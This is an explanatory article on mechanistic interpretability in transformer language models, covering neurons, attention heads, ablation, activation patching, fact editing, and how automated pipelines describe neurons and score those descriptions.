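# Describing neurons, ablating attention heads and editing facts in language models: methods and hazards

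## Neurons, attention heads and stored facts in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, by examining its internal parts as well as its behaviour. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design used in today's language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores using hundreds of thousands of small components whose settings come from training. No programmer assigned these components a purpose, so researchers have to find out what they do.

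One way to study a component is to describe it in words. Researchers collect the passages to which a neuron, the smallest component considered here, responds most strongly, and write down what the passages have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" as a typical description.

Researchers can also ablate a component, which means removing its contribution to see what changes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". The intact model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential". Without the six neurons, its top prediction was "crucial".

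Finally, researchers edit facts by changing some of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. For example, they might edit a model that completes "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo" so that it answers "Kyoto" but otherwise behaves as before.

This matters for safety because a model's answers are weak evidence of how it reached them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes neurons for this reason, since outputs alone may not reveal whether a model relies on biased heuristics or engages in deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot show that it lacks one. Ablation adds evidence about causes. If a detector trained on a model's internals flags deceptive reasoning, researchers need to intervene on those internals to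 learn whether the alarm was false. Editing offers some control, since a developer could correct a falsehood without retraining the model, although anyone else with access to the weights could plant one. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding a mechanism and confirming that it causes a behaviour does not guarantee reliable control over that behaviour.

### The residual stream

For each token in the text, a transformer starts from an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up for that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block followed by an MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). Each block computes something from the vector and adds its result back in. After *L* layers the vector at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

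r = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + … + attention_L + MLP_L

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate, and which does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless some component removes it by adding its negative. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one.

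### What a neuron computes

A neuron, in the sense used here, is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Its input is z, the residual stream at the current token after a rescaling step explained below. In an ordinary MLP the neuron has one input vector, w_in, and its activation is

a = f(w_in · z)

The dot product w_in · z multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when z points in the direction of w_in. The function f is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Training fixes w_out, so the text determines only what multiple of it the neuron adds.

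Many recent models, the Llama and OLMo families among them, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input vectors:

a = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

SiLU, also called Swish, is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation is the product of the gate, SiLU(w₁ · z), and w₂ · z, which can take either sign, so the activation can too. If w₁ · z is 2 and w₂ · z is −3, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about −5.3, so the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If w₁ · z is −1 instead, SiLU(−1) is about −0.27 and the activation is about +0.8. SiLU never falls below roughly −0.28, so activations with a negative gate are usually small.

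The signs of a gated neuron's two factors can change what the neuron appears to do. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". They expected mostly positive activations, based on its weights. But on about 20 million tokens of text, 67.7% of its activations combined a positive gate with a negative second factor, so the neuron usually lowered the score for "again". Its clearest pattern was in the 17.34% of cases where both factors were negative. The strongest of those often occurred on tokens such as "once", where "again" was a plausible next word. A tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, deal with the problem by counting every gated neuron as two features, one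 for each sign of its activation.

It makes sense to study single neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, since rotating them all, together with the matrices that read and write them, would not change the model's behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. They needed about a hundred times fewer neuron activations than coordinates of the MLP's output.

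### What an attention head moves

A neuron works on one token position at a time. Attention heads carry information between positions. To produce its output at position i, a head goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the (rescaled) residual stream at each position j, up to and including i, by a matrix W_V, which gives a value vector for that position.
2. It compares a "query" computed at position i with a "key" computed at each position j, and turns the results into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to 1.
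3. It averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

If the head puts a weight of 0.95 on an earlier name, its output is almost entirely what W_V and W_O extract from that name's position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the attention weights determine which positions the head takes information from, separately from W_V and W_O, which determine what it copies and in which direction it writes the copy. They also show that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add. Ablating a single head is therefore a well-defined experiment, because it removes one term from a sum.

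### From the residual stream to a logit

After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm, an older one, subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. (Similar steps come before each attention and MLP block and produce the z that neurons take as input.) The model then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

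Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore shift the logits to average zero. Arora and colleagues measure the difference between the logits of two candidate words, such as "is" and "are".

Since the residual stream is a sum, a logit is one too. Take a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream and three components, and let the unembedding row of the correct next token be (3, 1). The components write (1, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 1), which add up to (2, 2). The root mean square of (2, 2) is 2, so the normalized vector is (1, 1) and the logit is 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing each component's own vector by the same 2 and taking its dot product with (3, 1) splits the 4 into parts:

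| Component | Vector written | Direct effect on the correct logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Attention head | (2, 1) | 3.5 |
| Neuron | (−1, 1) | −1.0 |
| Sum | (2, 2) | 4.0 |

A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. It excludes any effect the component has through later components that use its output. The neuron in the table directly lowers the correct logit, but in a deeper model it might still help if a later head used its output. Splitting the logit into direct effects also depends on holding the divisor at 2. This is valid for one fixed run of the model, but removing a component will generally change the divisor.

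### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers remove a component by replacing its output, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of texts. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another text drawn from the data.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but it may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Rushing and Nanda found that it can strongly alter the length of the residual stream vector, which changes every logit through the normalization step. Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is constant across texts and removes only what varies, although the average may be a vector that the component never produces. Resample ablation always inserts a real output, but that output carries information from an unrelated text, so researchers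 average over many draws.

Resample ablation is a special case of activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one text, store a component's output, and insert it while the model processes another text. A well-chosen pair of texts makes the test much more precise. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are", and "The parent" by "is". If patching one head's output from the second text into the first moves the model from "are" towards "is", that head carries information about grammatical number. Causal tracing applies the same idea to locating stored facts.

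Shilov and colleagues zero-ablated all six "an" neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". The probability of the model's original first choice changed by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept the six "an" neurons, along with four neurons that are active on most texts, and removed all the others in the same six layers, which hold 86,016 neurons in total. This changed the probability by only 0.08. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage because they duplicate each other's work, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered. Ablation can also understate a component's role because later parts of the model change their output in response, an effect known as self-repair.

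### Neurons with more than one meaning

A neuron is easiest to describe when it responds to one thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader.

A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (distinct properties of its input) than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The networks kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when most features were present at once, but when each feature was rarely present, they kept more features, which shared dimensions.

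The simplest arrangement Elhage and colleagues found puts two features on one axis, one as the positive direction and the other as the negative. If only one feature is present, its sign identifies it, and a ReLU can filter out the false signal for the other. If both are present, they cancel and the network makes an error, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, both appear together in only 0.01%, so the network can represent an extra feature while rarely making this error.

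Researchers don't yet know whether this explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. The idea still led much of the field to switch from studying neurons to training sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a model's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at once.

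Recent results have renewed interest in neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that neurons and sparse autoencoders scored in a similar range on a standard set of eight measures. Arora and colleagues could account for subject–verb agreement almost completely with about 200 neurons. But polysemanticity remains. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned substitutes for MLP layers. Neurons were about as consistent in meaning as transcoder features at their highest activations but noticeably less consistent over their whole range of activation, which is a problem for any description based only on a neuron's strongest examples.

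### Facts as entries in a memory

Research on fact editing represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Japan, capital, Tokyo). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. It should leave other facts about the same subject unchanged, such as (Japan, continent, Asia).

Editing a fact by changing weights requires some idea of where the model stores it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) makes the leading proposal. It observes that the formula for an MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, is almost the same as that for a key-value memory, which compares a query with a list of keys and returns the values attached to those that match. A neuron's input vector acts as the key and its output vector as the value. On this view, some neurons would respond to the combination of "Japan" and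 "capital" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Tokyo". Ye and colleagues apply the same interpretation to gated MLPs.

The evidence for the keys is fairly good. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and gave graduate students the 25 sentence openings that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, which is a sign of polysemanticity. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly shared words, such as "substitutes" at the end of each opening, while those in the higher layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

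The values fit less well. Geva and colleagues converted each output vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and agreement rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons still lack a value that obviously matches their key. In at least 68% of examples, a layer's top prediction also differed from that of every one of its neurons, so single neurons usually did not decide the outcome.

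These neurons also mostly captured turns of phrase, such as one that promotes "each" after "bees and wasps resemble", which is different from storing a fact about Japan. Recalling a fact may also involve several stages. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, many neurons strengthen a direction that they detect in the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this builds up the model's representation of a subject before later components extract the answer. The key-value picture therefore remains a hypothesis when applied to facts. Rank-one editing relies on this picture because it overwrites a single association in one MLP layer, and a fact assembled over several layers would have no single entry to overwrite.

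## Collecting a neuron's top-activating examples and describing them

Geva and colleagues had graduate students read the text that most activated each of 160 neurons, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a member of the team described 100 of them by hand, taking about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, describing every neuron in the model once would take more than 27,000 hours.

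To describe a neuron, researchers run a large body of text through the model under study and save the excerpts on which the neuron's activation is highest. They then ask a language model, called the explainer, what the excerpts have in common. The choices made at each step affect the description.

### From vision neurons to GPT-2

Early tools for image models could only choose a neuron's label from a fixed list of colours, objects and the like. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions. MILAN represents a neuron by an exemplar set E: the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask showing where the activation exceeds the neuron's own 99th percentile. It then searches for the description d with the highest value of

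log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those image regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to grass near animals. If "grass" has p(d | E) = 0.2 and p(d) = 0.1, it scores −1.15. If "grass near animals" has p(d | E) = 0.1 and p(d) = 0.001, it scores higher, at −0.92, although people are only half as likely to write it. MILAN learned both probabilities from about 60,000 human-written descriptions of 20,000 neurons. It still made mistakes. For example, its description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

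In May 2023 OpenAI applied the idea to text, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model, and for each neuron gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8 for predicting their neurons' activations, but the vast majority scored poorly.

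The data from this project contain an error. In August 2023 the team announced in the notes to its code release, OpenAI's *Automated interpretability* (2023), that it had mistakenly run GPT-2 with an optimized variant of the GELU activation function (a smooth relative of ReLU) instead of the original. In GPT-2 small, the recorded activations were off by a median of 0.009, and by more than 0.17 in one case in a thousand. Errors this small are unlikely to reorder excerpts whose activations differ by much, but anyone who reruns GPT-2 correctly will get slightly different numbers.

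### Choosing the text

Choi and colleagues at Transluce set out to describe every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because it is a chat model initially trained on web text, they combined all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, with 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The chat data affected the descriptions. For 109 neurons, the explainer proposed at least one description that mentioned the chat format's special tokens, which ordinary web pages don't contain.

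A large corpus helps with neurons that respond to something rare. OpenAI's 60,000 excerpts contain 3.8 million tokens. A phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens would probably be missing from them, but should appear about a thousand times in 10 billion tokens. Processing a larger corpus takes more computing time, so Gerstner and Schütze kept theirs to about 20 million tokens.

Excerpt length is a similar compromise. Choi and colleagues used inputs of 95 tokens. The first 30 were the standard opening of a Llama conversation, a system message that gives the model some dates. For chats, they took the first 95 tokens, including the opening. For web pages, they took 65 consecutive tokens from a random place and put the opening in front, so that the model processed the passage as if a user had sent it. They therefore recorded the neurons' activations in the setting where people use the model.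 But 65 tokens are too few to reveal that a neuron tracks something from several paragraphs earlier.

Very short excerpts leave out much of the context that activates a neuron. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each earlier token contributed to a neuron's activation, for 128 neurons in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Some pipelines nevertheless show the explainer fewer than eight preceding tokens. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which describes learned features similar to those of sparse autoencoders, gives it five tokens on each side of the active token. Text after the active token can't have caused the activation, because attention heads read only from the current and earlier positions. Gerstner and Schütze end their excerpts two tokens after the active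 token.

### Ranking the excerpts, separately for each sign

A 95-token input gives 95 activations, and Choi and colleagues ranked inputs by the largest one. If a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 9, 0 on one short text and 3, 3, 3, 3 on another, ranking by the maximum puts the first text on top, whereas ranking by the average puts the second on top. The maximum works well for a neuron that fires on a single word, because low activations on the surrounding words don't lower the score. It works less well for a neuron that is moderately active throughout a passage, such as one that responds to the passage's language, because its top-ranked texts may be ones that happen to contain a spike.

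A page that uses the same word twenty times could also distort the list by filling it. Gerstner and Schütze prevent this by including each text at most once per list.

Llama's gated neurons can have negative activations, so Choi and colleagues collected two sets of examples for every neuron, one from each end of the ranking, and described them separately. One neuron's most positive excerpts mention the east coast and the Eastern Sierra, and one of them contains a time stamp ending in "-0500", the winter offset of US Eastern time. Its most negative excerpts mention Portland, Puget Sound, the Strait of Juan de Fuca and Kent in Washington state, all in or around the Pacific Northwest. Someone who saw only the positive excerpts would take it for an east-coast neuron and miss that it adds the opposite vector to the residual stream when the text concerns the northwest.

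Choi and colleagues call this neuron "West/East coast". The name does not quite fit, because the Eastern Sierra is in California. The neuron may respond partly to the word "eastern", regardless of where the place is.

Two sets of examples can still be too few, as with the "again" neuron, so Gerstner and Schütze keep 16 examples for each of the four sign combinations of a gated neuron's two factors.

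### Showing the examples to the explainer

OpenAI gave GPT-4 each excerpt as a list, with one token per line followed by its activation. Lee and colleagues noted that this format takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and makes the text hard to read. They tried keeping the text intact, with square brackets around the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 886. They also tried plain text followed by a list of the active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, average scores on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 with OpenAI's format to 0.113 with brackets and 0.125 with the list. With GPT-4, the formats did about equally well, so the main gain for a stronger explainer was a shorter prompt.

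Choi and colleagues adopted the bracket idea, using double curly braces, and found that it worked better than the token-by-token format with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer. They marked tokens whose activation was above a quantile, which they adjusted so that every prompt had at least three marked tokens. The prompt shows which tokens passed the threshold, but no longer shows how active they were.

The threshold for marking a token varies between papers. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) marks every token whose activation is above 10% of the feature's highest activation anywhere in the corpus. Another common rule is to mark tokens above 30% of the highest activation in the same excerpt. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) replaces that rule with a fixed threshold for each feature. The choice makes little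 difference for top-activating examples but matters more for weak ones, because the 30% rule always marks at least one token and the explainer can't tell that the activation was weak.

Choi and colleagues put 10 to 20 examples in each prompt, while OpenAI used five. Five examples are more likely to all share an accidental property, such as coming from news articles. The prompt also included instructions and one solved case from OpenAI's 19 handwritten "neuron puzzles", which are invented activation patterns with a known answer. Adding more solved cases lowered the scores, as did asking the explainer to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes make the candidate descriptions less varied. But that can't explain why extra solved cases also lowered the scores when the researchers generated only one description per neuron.

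The instructions usually include some facts about how neurons work. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tell the explainer that a neuron activates word by word and that later words can't affect it. Without these facts, the explainer might well describe a neuron by the text that follows the marked token.

### Drawing 25 descriptions and keeping one

An explainer's first description of a neuron is often wrong, so Choi and colleagues used best-of-k sampling. They generated many candidate descriptions (k of them) for each neuron, varying the examples and the solved case between prompts. They kept the candidate from which a second model, the simulator, best predicted the neuron's activations on held-out text.

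They illustrate it with neuron L31/N8883, which is in the model's last layer. Its top excerpts include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report, an Italian sentence about black holes and a Russian passage about data sets. They have no topic, language or even alphabet in common. But the notice contains "ABLE", the bug report "NOTABUG", the Italian sentence "stabilito" and the Russian passage "наборов", in which the second to fourth letters are the Cyrillic equivalent of "abo". The explainer produced these five candidates for the neuron's positive activations:

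| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Certain technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |

Two of the failed candidates are close to the right answer. The second has the correct letters but wrongly requires them to be capitals, and the last is based on the meaning of words like "stable" when only the spelling matters. The other two are so vague that they would fit a large part of the corpus.

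A pipeline that drew only one description would have had an 80% chance of getting a bad one. If each new candidate has a 20% chance of being right, as this small sample suggests, then 25 candidates will all be wrong only 0.4% of the time (0.8²⁵). Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best candidate follows a power law in the number of candidates, k, with most of the gain coming from the first few extra draws. The highest of 25 scores is also partly due to luck, but when they rescored the winning descriptions for 100 neurons on fresh text, the scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

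They then used the winning descriptions to train better explainers, a technique called distillation:

1. They drew 50 candidates from GPT-4o-mini for both signs of 2,000 neurons and kept the best one for each.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning description directly from the examples. The original model would need about 150 candidates to match what the fine-tuned one achieved with 50.
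3. They used the fine-tuned model to describe all 458,752 neurons, drawing 25 candidates for each sign. These descriptions make up Transluce's public database.
4. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database entries for 8,000 neurons.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter explainer scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o-mini version used to train it. The database still contains the GPT-4o-mini descriptions because OpenAI's servers could generate descriptions faster than Transluce's GPUs could.

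Describing the whole model took 51 billion input tokens and 0.6 billion output tokens, and cost $15,951. Scoring the candidate descriptions took 2,891 GPU hours and cost another $5,174, bringing the total to $21,125, or about $0.046 per neuron. Most of the money went on having the explainer read examples, because each candidate description took about 2,200 tokens of input and was only about 26 tokens long. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. That is less than a tenth of a cent per feature, though for a different kind of unit and a different procedure.

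Other researchers can now look up neurons in Transluce's database without running the pipeline themselves. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) did so to study how the model handles ethical questions. Transluce's system also groups neurons. A model shortens their descriptions, an algorithm clusters the shortened versions by similarity, and each cluster gets a title. The study notes that the pipeline tests each neuron's description against its activations but never tests the titles. A title summarizes the shortened descriptions, and it can sound right even if it fits few of the neurons in its cluster.

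### What later pipelines changed

#### Information about causes and effects

Top-activating examples show when a neuron fires but not what it does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the excerpts would look the same in both cases.

Many newer pipelines therefore also show the explainer which next tokens the neuron promotes. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model components, added the most promoted tokens to its version of OpenAI's prompt in May 2025, according to its page for *np_token-act-pair-logits*. It also began asking for more concise wording, without fillers like "phrases related to". In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give the explainer five text examples and the most promoted and most suppressed tokens. The explainer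 can then label a feature by its output, for example as one that makes the model produce a particular word.

Arora and colleagues used Transluce's 8B explainer but marked the tokens that caused the activation instead of those on which it occurred. In a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a neuron might fire on a later word because "Dallas" came earlier, and ordinary marking would direct the explainer to the later word instead of "Dallas". They had a second model describe the effect on the output separately. Their descriptions apply to groups of neurons on a chosen set of prompts, so they may not hold for other text.

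*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) relies less on the corpus. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into several "channels" and gives the explainer the 50 vocabulary tokens most closely tied to each, plus up to five text examples. In the published side-by-side comparisons, which are selected cases, the resulting descriptions are often more specific than those from examples alone, especially for grammatical patterns.

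#### Several descriptions for one neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces PRISM, a method that writes several descriptions of a polysemantic neuron instead of one. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), PRISM samples excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by similarity and describes each cluster. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL received separate descriptions for quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Because the number of clusters is fixed at five, a neuron with one meaning will get five similar descriptions. PRISM also measures how much a neuron's descriptions differ.

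Liu and colleagues' *NeuronScope* lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions from the top examples, then splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups these conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites one description per group for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions each round using the scores of earlier ones. The rewriting raised average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 over the same pipeline without it. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and two or three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

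It isn't clear that these are real counts of meanings, because splitting descriptions can duplicate a meaning or lose one. For one Llama neuron, a description in Transluce's style listed US towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater, often near the name of a university. *NeuronScope* replaced it with three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any populated place in the world. The third includes the other two and is arguably less informative than the original. For another neuron, the pipeline went from three broad descriptions to 16 conditions and then to six final descriptions. One of the original three was about words like "calculate" and "compute", but none of the final six mentions calculation. Three of the six concern comments or the "#" symbol in program code.

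#### Weaker and inactive examples

Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on neurons that were active well below their maximum. Recent pipelines for describing sparse autoencoder features often include examples with weaker activations. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activations into four ranges by strength and takes five examples from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* combines the ten strongest examples with 15 on which the feature is inactive. The inactive examples help the explainer rule out descriptions that are too broad. If several of them are contracts, for instance, the explainer has a reason to look for something narrower than "legal text".

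The random draw of examples can affect scores more than the differences researchers are trying to measure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features on a small model, Pythia-160M. The draw accounted for 59% of the variation in one kind of score, while the design of the autoencoder, which such scores are often meant to compare, accounted for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Each corpus had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, so results from a corpus as large as Transluce's may be steadier. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the settings they use to collect examples along with their scores, because a difference between two sets of descriptions may come only from the examples.

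## Scoring a neuron description

Two descriptions of the same neuron can both sound right, so researchers need a way to tell which is better. Most scores measure how well a description predicts the neuron's activations on text that the explainer was not given. The best known is the simulation score, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. Choi and colleagues used it to choose among their 25 candidate descriptions.

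### Simulation scoring

OpenAI's version works as follows:

1. Researchers take ten new excerpts, five on which the neuron fires most strongly and five drawn at random.
2. A language model called the simulator receives the description and an excerpt, but not the activations. For each token it gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10.
3. The average of those numbers, weighted by probability, is the predicted activation. If the simulator gives 0 a probability of 0.7 and 10 a probability of 0.3, the prediction is 3.
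4. Researchers pool the tokens from all ten excerpts and compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes right.

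The random excerpts penalize vague descriptions. If every excerpt were full of strong activations, a simulator given only the description "English text" could predict high values everywhere with little penalty. Random excerpts alone don't work well either, because most neurons fire so rarely that a small sample may contain no strong activations. OpenAI also included top excerpts because a polysemantic neuron may have no short description that fits everything it does, and the top excerpts at least show whether the method can describe its strongest behaviour.

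Suppose a neuron fires on "stop", but only after "don't". On the text "They don't stop at stop signs", counting each word as one token, its activations are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). A simulator given the description "the word 'stop'" predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0). The averages are 1.67 and 3.33, and the correlation is 66.7 / 105.4 = 0.63. The description is wrong at one of the two tokens where it predicts activity, yet it scores higher than most neuron descriptions.

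A description that is too narrow lowers the score just as much as one that is too broad. If the neuron also fires after "won't" and the description mentions only "don't", the score on "We don't stop, they won't stop" is again 0.63. EleutherAI nevertheless warned that simulation scoring favours broad descriptions. This happens because of how the excerpts are chosen. Top excerpts will probably include "won't stop", where the narrow description fails. The broad description loses points only if an excerpt happens to contain "stop" without "don't".

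Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculated how unlikely a few random texts are to expose an error in a description. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", a sample of five random texts has only about a 0.5% chance of including it. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description can get a perfect score despite being wrong about 2001.

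### What the average scores show

The descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI generated with GPT-4 scored only about 0.15 on average and were worse than those written by people. Scores were also lower for neurons in later layers and in larger models.

Choi and colleagues did much better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 100 random neurons, their automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the neurons. The expert was chosen from four people for getting the highest scores, and could test drafts on the simulator and revise them. But the expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the automatic method tried 25 and so had many more chances to find a high-scoring one.

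The simulator may also have favoured the automatic descriptions. Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned it on descriptions from a similar explainer, which made it fast enough to score every neuron but may have taught it patterns that people wouldn't recognize. They repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted in OpenAI's way. The automatic descriptions still led, but with an average of 0.38 to the human descriptions' 0.34. Changing the simulator lowered the automatic average by 0.23, far more than the difference between human and automatic descriptions, so a score of 0.61 means little unless the reader knows which simulator produced it.

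The average of 0.61 is a correlation, not the share of descriptions that are right. It corresponds to explaining about 37% of the variance in a neuron's activations (0.61²). Each test used 25 excerpts, 20 of which were top-activating ones. Scores also vary widely between neurons. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, they form two separate groups, one high and one low.

Later scores are hard to compare with these. Liu and colleagues' *NeuronScope* gives each neuron several descriptions, whose average scores ranged from 0.39 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.66 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. But each description targets the excerpts for only one of the neuron's meanings, which is easier than covering all of them.

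### Measuring precision and recall

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's best descriptions with a method that doesn't depend on a lucky random excerpt. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and measured two error rates.

To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description, placed each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired, which it did 64% of the time. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them, which it did for 50%. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real descriptions did contain information about their neurons.

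One neuron's description was "days of the week", but the neuron did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping and did fire in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not predict which descriptions would do well. However, the scores were all above 0.8, and this narrow range would weaken any relationship.

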